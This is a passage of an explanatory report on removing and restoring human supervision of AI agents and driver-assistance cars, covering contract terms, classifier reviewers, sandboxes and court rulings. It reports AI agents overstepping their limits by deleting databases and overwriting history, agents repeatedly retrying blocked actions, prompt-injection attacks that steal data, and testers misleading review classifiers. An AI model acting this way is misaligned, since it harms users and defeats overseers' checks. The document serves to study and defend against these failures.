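Developers of general-purpose AI models can't check whether every doctor or loan officer who uses the models is paying attention, so they require human supervision in their terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, credit, housing, insurance, medicine and law enforcement.

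Anthropic's policy, as revised in 2025, requires a qualified professional to review certain high-risk output, such as legal or medical advice, before it reaches a consumer. The company explained that the requirement does not cover dealings between businesses, so it may not apply to a tool that a hospital's suppliers use among themselves.

A term of this kind makes the intended use clear, and an honest customer can design a workflow around it. Enforcing it is harder, because both companies reserve the right to cut off customers who break their rules but must first detect the violation. A bank, for example, usually reviews loan decisions in its own software, where the developer can't see the reviews.

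Even a severe penalty may not deter users who are unlikely to be caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company saves $50,000 a year by skipping human review and would lose $200,000 if the developer cut off its access. Skipping the review pays unless the chance of being caught is at least 25% a year. If the chance is 2%, the expected penalty is only $4,000 a year. A developer therefore gains more from better detection than from a harsher clause.

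A contract term requiring human review would be easier to enforce if the developer could check compliance. The customer could agree to record how long each review takes and how often reviewers correct serious errors, and to let an auditor test reviewers with planted errors. A developer could reserve these conditions for its largest customers in medicine, credit or policing, because small clinics couldn't afford them. Reviewers would have reason to object if their employer used the same records to punish slow work.

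The remaining penalty is to end the contract, which hurts both sides. The developer loses almost nothing by cutting off a small customer but could lose millions of dollars by cutting off a large one, and a competitor may then take on the customer without asking about human review.

### When the Pentagon refused Anthropic's limits

The US Department of Defense was already using Claude when it got into a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The weapons limit required human supervision, much like the rule that a doctor must check medical advice. The Pentagon refused and insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

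Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger both soldiers and civilians. It didn't oppose all military use, and it didn't object to partially autonomous weapons. On surveillance, it argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of someone's life, and that the law doesn't yet adequately address this.

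The Pentagon replied that the government decides how to use a lawful military tool, and that a private supplier shouldn't have a veto. Officials also denied planning to use Claude in the ways Anthropic feared. Even without such plans, the government had a reason to resist the limit. Commanders might have to ask during a crisis whether an operation was allowed, and the answer could depend on how a company interpreted words such as "autonomous".

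The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

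On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. The judges ruled on the government's power to designate a supplier, so the decision doesn't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any developer that wants to enforce limits on important customers. Enforcement requires some power over the system after the sale, such as the ability to change the model or cut off access. Tesla has this power over its cars and uses it to suspend inattentive drivers. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could do the same during a war. A stronger ability to enforce human supervision may therefore make a developer's product look more dangerous to a customer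 that depends on it.

Anthropic kept its limits but lost a major customer and entered a long legal fight. A company with less money or fewer other customers might have given in. A developer's refusal also restricts only its own model. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after the dispute became public, so whether a person supervises the military's AI depends on the government's rules and on the terms that every other supplier accepts.

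## Replacing the human check with automatic safeguards

Warnings, lockouts and contract terms are meant to keep a person supervising. A developer can instead accept that some users will leave the system unattended, and make that less dangerous by limiting the damage an error can do or by giving the supervisor's job to software.

Stricter approval prompts alone wouldn't solve the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the user got a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files.

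### Limiting what an agent can damage

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on files and network connections, so they apply even when no one is watching. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both limits. A hijacked agent could send the user's passwords to a stranger if there were no network limit. If only the network were limited, the agent could tamper with the computer to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

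According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless the user has changed a setting. The agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode this retry runs without a permission prompt. Someone who turns on the sandbox and turns off the prompts may therefore have much less protection than they think, unless they also disable the retry.

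An agent often needs to reach outside services to do its job, and narrow credentials protect the user when it does. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could do so because a token for managing web addresses also allowed deletions. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, so even a hijacked agent can't leak them. The agent gets a limited credential instead, and a separate program checks each request before adding the real one. For example, it checks that the agent is sending changes only to the agreed branch of the project.

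Backups and delayed deletion let users reverse an error. Backups have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, unlike the PocketOS backups, which were deleted along with the database.

Some errors can't be reversed. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a file system that shows a coding agent what each command changed, so that the agent can undo the damage. With this file system, 21.2% of 682 risky benchmark tasks still ended in harm, no better than the 19.7% without any safeguard. One reason is that an agent can't undo sending out a password.

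These measures reduce the dangerous error rate in the harm-rate formula, because a mistake in a disposable copy does no lasting harm. They work equally well for careful and careless users. But they can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. For example, an agent that updates a shop's prices can set the wrong ones from inside any sandbox.

### Cars that stop when the driver doesn't respond

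Restoring a backup can't reverse the harm from a car crash, so a car must stop if its driver ignores its prompts, as UN Regulation No 171 requires.

This can greatly reduce the time a car drives unsupervised. Suppose a driver falls asleep for an hour at 100 km/h. The monitor detects this at once, gives warnings for 15 seconds and then brakes gently, slowing the car by 2 metres per second every second. The car stops after another 14 seconds and about 190 metres. It has driven unsupervised for about half a minute instead of an hour, so it has had less than a hundredth of the time to make a dangerous error.

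Stopping is also risky, because another driver may hit a car standing in a motorway lane at night, as the two Ford drivers in the NTSB's investigation did. Braking harder shortens the unsupervised drive but gives the drivers behind less time to react. The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop, but the car may have to change lanes unsupervised to reach it.

Automatic stopping may help a driver who dozes off or has a stroke, but it may never trigger for one who has fooled the monitor. It is therefore least useful for people who deliberately remove supervision.

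### How auto mode reviews an action

In March 2026, Anthropic described how auto mode's classifier reviews a coding agent's actions, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the current order of the steps:

1. The user's own rules apply first. They can block an action, require a prompt or let the action run. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows every Python command.
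2. Actions that only read files run without review, and so do most edits inside the project folder. Anthropic's reasoning is that programmers can inspect those edits later with version control, which keeps a history of the project.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter. The classifier answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier takes a slower second look and reasons about the action before deciding.
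5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier may lack facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a real list or the agent made it up.

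Some of auto mode's blocks depend on what the user asked for. It normally blocks a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, unless the user has asked the agent to force-push that particular branch. Asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push. Other blocks, such as the one on sending confidential data to outsiders, hold even if the user asks.

The return to manual approval works only if someone is there to answer. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end an unattended run after too many blocks. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This lets the agent finish the rest of its work, but it also gives it more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting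 at least one through in three attempts and an 84% chance in ten. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that finds a safe alternative stops trying, but the calculation shows why a limit is useful.

### What the March 2026 results show

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look cut this to 0.4%.

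Adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of these, while the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval). At 30%, users would suffer more than three times as much harm as at 9%. The estimate for harmless actions is much more precise because it is based on many more cases.

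The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. Real cases are still valuable, and they are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous and somebody has to record it.

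In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had allowed. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of this weakness, used 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as how much the agent should delete. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions that followed. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

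These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and Anthropic has changed auto mode since April. They show that a single miss rate is not very informative without a description of the errors it counts.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

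The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Harm from these commands is proportional to the number missed, according to the harm-rate formula. The testers missed 910 and the classifier missed 116, about one-eighth as many. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

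Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer who tires for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because the one malicious request arrives when the reviewer is approving by habit. The experiment's results fit this argument, but testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

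The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester got only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with.

### Would users do better on their own projects?

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A programmer who recognises the name of the company's live database would probably take more care with it. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary use.

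Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. It also published the unflattering cases, including the six commands that only the testers blocked. But it didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The March result of 0.4% suggests that auto mode isn't nearly that strict, although it comes from an earlier version and different work.

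Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that every tester catches about one in seven, or that one tester in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, the careful testers would be worse off relying on the classifier. The table gives some evidence against the second case. If 13.6% of testers caught everything, they should have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but the testers blocked only six.

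Programmers who review code carefully may still approve commands carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that, among surveyed developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers in safety-critical work reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

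Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful review. In March, it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They can do this in auto mode by adding a rule that requires their approval for certain commands, although Anthropic warns that the same action written another way can run without that approval.

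The eightfold reduction is per dangerous command, but auto mode also lets people run agents for longer. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more proposed code changes. If dangerous commands also rose by 25%, misses would still fall about sixfold. But a user who replaced one supervised agent with ten that run all night could lose the whole benefit.

### Real sessions and Willison's criticism

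Evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Among the flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval.

Simon Willison, the programmer whose definition of an agent Anthropic has used, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but thinks it shouldn't be the main protection. In March, he wrote that he didn't trust AI-based defences against hidden instructions because they are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different decisions. He wanted a sandbox with fixed limits by default.

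The August results didn't change Willison's mind. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden instructions. He described a software package with instructions for the agent to fetch a helper program before running the tests. The helper program then steals data. The agent's command would look like ordinary setup, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. A sandbox without network access could stop the theft even if nobody recognised the program as malicious.

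The results he questioned came from Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack its agents with hidden instructions. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 2,160 attempts succeeded. But even with every safeguard off, only about two in 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so this test can't show how much the classifier adds.

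### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Auto-review handles only Codex's requests to leave its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

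| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, most edits in the project folder, and commands that the user's narrow rules allow | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| Limit on repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
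| Dangerous actions missed in the developer's test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last row doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. The two reviewers also do different jobs. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that actions the sandbox already permits run without review, so Codex's reviewer can't stop the agent from ruining files inside the sandbox. But the reviewer can make mistakes only about the other actions, which usually require the agent to ask for something unusual first.

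Codex's reviewer can use the result of an earlier command to check whether a request makes sense, but that result could contain text meant to mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and that OpenAI was working on fixes. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

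The Trajectory Labs test gives clearer evidence for Auto-review than for auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the sandbox and reviewer together cut the success rate by more than two thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version, which may perform differently.

### Running a command before approving it

Both classifiers have trouble when a harmless-looking command starts a harmful program. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that clears old files and rebuilds a project. Each project defines what the command does, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

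One solution, Caper, takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there and gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper, which blocked only 1% of the harmless twins. When the same reviewer judged without seeing the effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, so the report of those effects mattered more than the reviewer's strictness.

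The comparison isn't a fair test of Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI and used a third company's model as the agent. They also designed the 102 tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses.

Caper works only if the trial run can't affect anything outside the sandbox, so Wu and colleagues cut off its network access. An agent that has to send a payment or change a live database can't try the action and then undo it.

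### When an agent needs a new safety case

If the developer expects the user to be asleep, it has to show that the software is safe enough without a person to catch errors. This is a different safety case from the original one, even if the product keeps its name.

How a person uses auto mode affects which claim applies. A programmer who stays at the screen and answers the occasional prompt is somewhat like the driver of a Level 3 car, who may look away but must take over when asked. In a run from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., nobody can take over, so the agent is unsupervised. The programmer may review the proposed code in the morning, which can catch a bug but can't prevent the agent from deleting a live database at 2 a.m.

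Anthropic has also relaxed its advice on isolation. When it launched auto mode in March, it recommended using it in isolated environments. Its documentation now describes isolation as unnecessary, although it notes that a sandbox or container adds protection. The classifier may have improved enough to justify this change, but an error on an ordinary computer can do much more damage than one in a container. Assessing the risk therefore requires new evidence about the damage these errors cause, in addition to the earlier evidence about how often the classifier fails.

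A new safety case would also need a larger sample of real errors. To estimate a miss rate of about 11% to within two percentage points, Anthropic would need roughly 940 dangerous actions, 18 times as many as in the March sample. The safety case would have to cover the edits that never reach the classifier, and Anthropic would have to test again when a new model changes the kinds of errors the agent makes.

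Customers may have to revise their own safety arguments too. Hightower, who writes a newsletter about running coding agents, warned that under the new default, a company can no longer rely on a security rule that "the developer approves each action". The company needs to decide in advance what its agents may access, and keep records of what they did. OpenAI says Codex, for example, can export its approval decisions and the results of its actions.

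A classifier that does better than an inattentive user may still not make an agent safe to leave alone. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 89% of the dangerous ones. About one dangerous command would get through in every 91,000 commands, so a company whose agents run 100,000 commands a day would have about one such failure every day. That might be a minor nuisance if the agents work on disposable copies, but intolerable if they can delete customer records.

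## The user's legal responsibility

Someone who removes supervision usually remains legally responsible for what the system does. The user chose to start it, had reason to know it needed watching, and could have stopped it. An AI system can't pay damages or go to prison, so a user who blames it is asking a court to hold either its maker or no one responsible.

### Why a sleeping driver is still the driver

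In July 2025, a man in Chongqing, China, drank two beers with lunch, told his car to take him to his lawyer's office and fell asleep in the driver's seat. The car misrecognised the spoken destination and headed for a legal consultancy in another region. After about seven minutes of unanswered warnings, it stopped in the overtaking lane of a motorway.

The man appealed against his conviction for dangerous driving. According to 看看新闻's *男子醉酒开辅助驾驶却睡着了 被判危险驾驶罪* (2026), he blamed the navigation error and the failure of the warnings to stop the car in time, and claimed he had only meant to rest in the car. He also questioned whether the manufacturer's data was genuine, which is a reasonable worry when the company holding the evidence benefits if the driver is blamed. The data showed that someone in the driver's seat had fastened the seat belt, selected a gear and switched on the assistance. In tests,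 the car couldn't switch on the assistance by itself. The appeal court upheld his sentence of one month's detention and a 2,000 yuan fine.

China's Supreme People's Court applied the same reasoning to a defeat device in a guiding case it published in February 2026. HKU Law's *The ECLR Hub* (2023) explains that Chinese courts at all levels must refer to the main points of a guiding case when they decide similar cases.

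*已经醉酒的他将车辆“托付”智驾！发生事故致人受伤，被判处拘役三个月* (郭, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. The defendant, Wang, left his housing estate in Hangzhou at about 1:15 a.m. after drinking. He switched on the driver assistance, relied on a defeat device he had fitted himself, and moved to the passenger seat to sleep. About 20 minutes later, the car stopped near its destination and blocked the road. Passers-by found him and called the police. In September 2025, a court sentenced him to a month and 15 days in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

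Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) summarises the Supreme People's Court's rule that driver assistance doesn't replace the driver. Under this rule, someone who switches it on and uses an illegal accessory to evade its monitoring bears full legal responsibility, even if they are sitting in another seat.

Chinese courts have convicted other sleeping drivers who apparently used no device. In Hunan province in February 2026, a drunk driver's car hit a three-wheeled motorcycle and kept going until police stopped it. In October, a man in Hangzhou climbed into the back seat because the driver's seat was uncomfortable (章 and 金, 2026, *辅助驾驶≠自动驾驶！杭州一男子醉驾“放手”开车被依法追责*). His car stopped after five or six kilometres because it got no response from a driver.

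| Case | Alcohol per 100 ml of blood | Result of the drive | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, guiding case (defeat device) | 114.5 mg | Car blocked the road | 1 month 15 days, 4,000 yuan |
| Chongqing, July 2025 | Not reported | Car stopped on a motorway | 1 month, 2,000 yuan |
| Hunan, February 2026 | 241 mg | Two people injured | 3 months, 6,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou, October 2026 | 169 mg | Car stopped in a traffic lane | Detention and a fine, amounts not reported |

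All four men were charged because they were drunk. The prosecutor in the October case said the man had already broken the law by setting off drunk, whatever he did afterwards. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how a court would treat a sober driver with a defeat device. We also cannot tell whether the device lengthened Wang's sentence, because he had already lost his licence for six months in 2024 for driving after drinking.

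In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court went further in an opinion on AI disputes. 安 (2026), in *读懂最高法新规*, reports that drivers who evade monitoring with accessories they fitted themselves, and cause a crash, will be prosecuted if their conduct amounts to a crime. The rule applies whether or not the driver has been drinking, but only if there is a crash. A sober driver who sleeps at the wheel with such an accessory fitted and arrives safely seems to fall outside both this rule and the drunk-driving offence, although lesser traffic penalties may apply.

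A proposed change to Chinese traffic law would keep this position for Level 2 cars. The draft, which legislators first considered in August 2026, has a chapter on automated vehicles, according to 法治日报's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026). But the unofficial *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions* says that under Article 95, the ordinary rules apply when only driver assistance is on.

### Convictions without a defeat device

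Drivers outside China have also failed to shift the blame to the car. In May 2017, people in another vehicle filmed Bhavesh Patel in the passenger seat of his Tesla on England's M1 motorway, with Autopilot on and nobody behind the wheel. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving, and in 2018 St Albans Crown Court banned him from driving for 18 months and ordered him to do 100 hours of unpaid work. He hadn't crashed, and the case didn't depend on alcohol, so it is better evidence than the Chinese cases that leaving the driver's seat can itself be a crime.

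In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a motorway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. California prosecuted Aziz Riad, and he pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, which means he accepted conviction without admitting guilt. In 2023, a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

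Aziz Riad may not have removed human supervision. A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, although nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. His conviction shows that a driver can be criminally responsible for supervising badly. Someone who had planned not to supervise would presumably have a weaker defence. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, so no jury decided how much Autopilot reduced his blame.

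### California's ban on defeat devices

Section 28155 of California's Vehicle Code also bans the devices themselves. The governor signed the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1313* (2024), on 25 September 2024. California DMV's *Driver Monitoring Defeat Devices* (2024) confirms that it took effect on 1 January 2025.

The section contains two bans:

- A vehicle may not carry a device that someone designed, marketed or is using to interfere with the monitoring of a driver who uses driver assistance or more advanced automation.
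- Nobody may use, buy, possess, make, sell, advertise or distribute a device specifically designed for that purpose.

The first ban covers an ordinary household object as soon as a driver attaches it to the car to fool the monitor. The second doesn't, because nobody designed the object for that purpose. This protects shops that sell harmless things, but it also gives dishonest sellers a way to evade the ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its analysis of the bill, *SB 1313* (2024), that the Autopilot Buddy, the steering-wheel weight that NHTSA acted against in 2018, was still on sale as a "Tesla cellphone holder". Its seller could dispute what it was designed for, but a driver caught using one to fool the monitor would have little defense.

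The section exempts manufacturers with a permit to test self-driving cars, repairs and software updates, and changes that disabled drivers need under federal law. It also doesn't stop anyone from taking immediate steps to protect people in the car.

The main dispute was about privacy. The group Oakland Privacy opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, partly because cabin cameras can record much more than a driver's attention. The committee proposed amendments so that drivers could still cover the camera when the assistance was off. Tesla and an association of carmakers supported the bill.

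The penalty is small. A violation is an infraction, the lowest class of offence in California, and carries no jail time. According to the committee, the usual maximum fine is $100 for a first infraction, $200 for a second and $250 for a third, though surcharges multiply these amounts. Fines of this size could still deter some owners, but probably not a company that sells thousands of devices.

The section may also be too narrow, because it refers throughout to a "device". It's unclear whether that covers someone who only changes the car's software to weaken the monitoring. It also isn't clear whether any other US state has a comparable ban. Without one, police can use general laws on reckless driving, but they usually have to catch someone driving dangerously first, whereas possessing the device is enough to violate section 28155.

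### When the user isn't the only one responsible

A user can be guilty of an offence without owing all the damages. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, a Florida jury assigned the driver 67% of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash. In China, the Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 lets victims sue a careless driver together with the maker or seller of a defective car. The defendants pay according to their shares of responsibility, or equally if the court can't determine those shares.

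An official commentary on the opinion argues that this helps victims when the driver can't afford to pay. But victims may still not be fully compensated. Suppose the damage comes to 1 million yuan and a court assigns 70% of it to the driver and 30% to the manufacturer. If the driver has no money or insurance, the victim gets 300,000 yuan from the manufacturer and loses the rest.

Civil claims for negligence also depend on whether supervision would have prevented the crash. If even an attentive driver couldn't have corrected the car's error, sleeping at the wheel may have been reckless, but it didn't cause the crash. Prosecutors in drunk-driving cases usually don't have to prove that the drinking caused any harm, which is one reason they can win these cases easily.

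Responsibility is hardest to assign when one party removed the supervision and another was supposed to provide it. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be watching the road. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, although the company had designed the job and chosen to put only one person in the car. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. An officer or doctor who signs AI drafts without enough time to check them could be in a similar position.

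### What the EU AI Act requires of organisations

The EU's AI Act puts some of this responsibility on the organisation. A person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority is a *deployer*, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The system's developer is a *provider*. The Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help the police evaluate evidence.

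Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An employer that tells staff to approve every recommendation breaks these rules even if its written policy names a reviewer. One that gives a trained reviewer ten seconds per application probably does too, because the reviewer has too little time to use their authority and support. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

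Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If a company buys a general chatbot for writing emails and sets it to rank job applicants, the company takes on the provider's duties for that use, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The original developer must normally cooperate, but doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

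A deployer that removes a reviewer from a system that is already high-risk is less certain to become its provider. It does if it substantially modifies the system, and the Act's definition of a substantial modification includes some changes to the intended purpose. Because the intended purpose covers the conditions of use in the provider's instructions, a company that reconfigures a tool to act without the required review may have substantially modified it. If staff merely stop reading the output, the system itself hasn't changed, so a charge of breaching Article 26 fits better.

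These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. EU negotiators later agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act places few duties on the other users in these examples. A private driver isn't a deployer, and the duties in Article 26 don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't high-risk, even when it can delete a company's database.

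### "The AI did it" is no defence in California

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used any kind of AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company that let an agent run all night therefore can't escape a claim by pointing out that nobody told the agent to delete anything.

AB 316 prevents users and developers from blaming the software as if it were another person, but it doesn't make the user automatically liable. The person suing still has to prove negligence or another legal basis for the claim. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its own conduct didn't cause it, or that someone else shares the fault. A user and a developer can therefore each blame the other.

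### Who pays when an unattended coding agent harms someone else

No court appears to have decided who pays when an unattended coding agent damages a third party's data or business. General contract and negligence law would apply and could produce quite different results for different victims.

The PocketOS deletion is an example, although it isn't known which approval mode was on. The car-rental companies that lost their bookings were PocketOS's customers, so they would first seek compensation under their contracts with PocketOS. Such contracts often cap compensation. PocketOS could then try to recover its losses from the companies that supplied the agent, the model or the hosting, but software terms commonly limit those claims too. A traveller who found no car waiting would probably have a claim only against the rental company.

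A victim with no contract would usually have to prove negligence, and many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The victim would also have to show that proper supervision would probably have prevented the damage. A user who had turned off the prompts might argue that a prompt wouldn't have helped, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. The testers' carelessness weakens this argument, because courts ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

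The victim may not need to rely on the missing prompt, because giving any agent access to live customer data without a sandbox or a separate backup could be negligent even if someone was watching. A user who ran bypass mode on a live system would also have ignored Anthropic's written advice. If the user was an employee doing their job, the employer would usually have to compensate the victim, even if its policy prohibited bypass mode.

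In the closest well-known ruling, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The claim was small, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The passenger was also a customer of Air Canada, so the ruling doesn't settle what a company owes to a stranger whose data its agent deletes.

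## How a developer's responsibility changes when it knows

A user can be at fault for removing supervision without this clearing the developer. How much the developer owes depends on whether it should have expected the misuse, what it has learned since, and whether it could have done anything about it. In the case of drivers who defeat a car's monitor, the duties might grow like this:

| What the developer knows | Example | What it should do |
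|---|---|---|
| It has no reason to expect the misuse | A driver uses a trick that no careful engineer would have predicted | Take ordinary care over the design |
| It should expect the misuse | Engineers can tell before launch that some drivers will want to look away | Design against it where practical, warn drivers, and watch for it after launch |
| It has reports of the misuse | Police find a steering-wheel weight in a Tesla | Investigate, look for similar cases and warn other users |
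| It knows of a pattern and has a remedy | Records show thousands of weights, and an update could detect them | Correct the product, or withdraw the feature if that fails |

The last column is roughly what ordinary morality requires. Courts that award damages often require less, because they are making one party pay for a loss that another helped to cause. Regulators who order a recall can require more, because they are trying to prevent future accidents.

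### Misuse nobody could foresee

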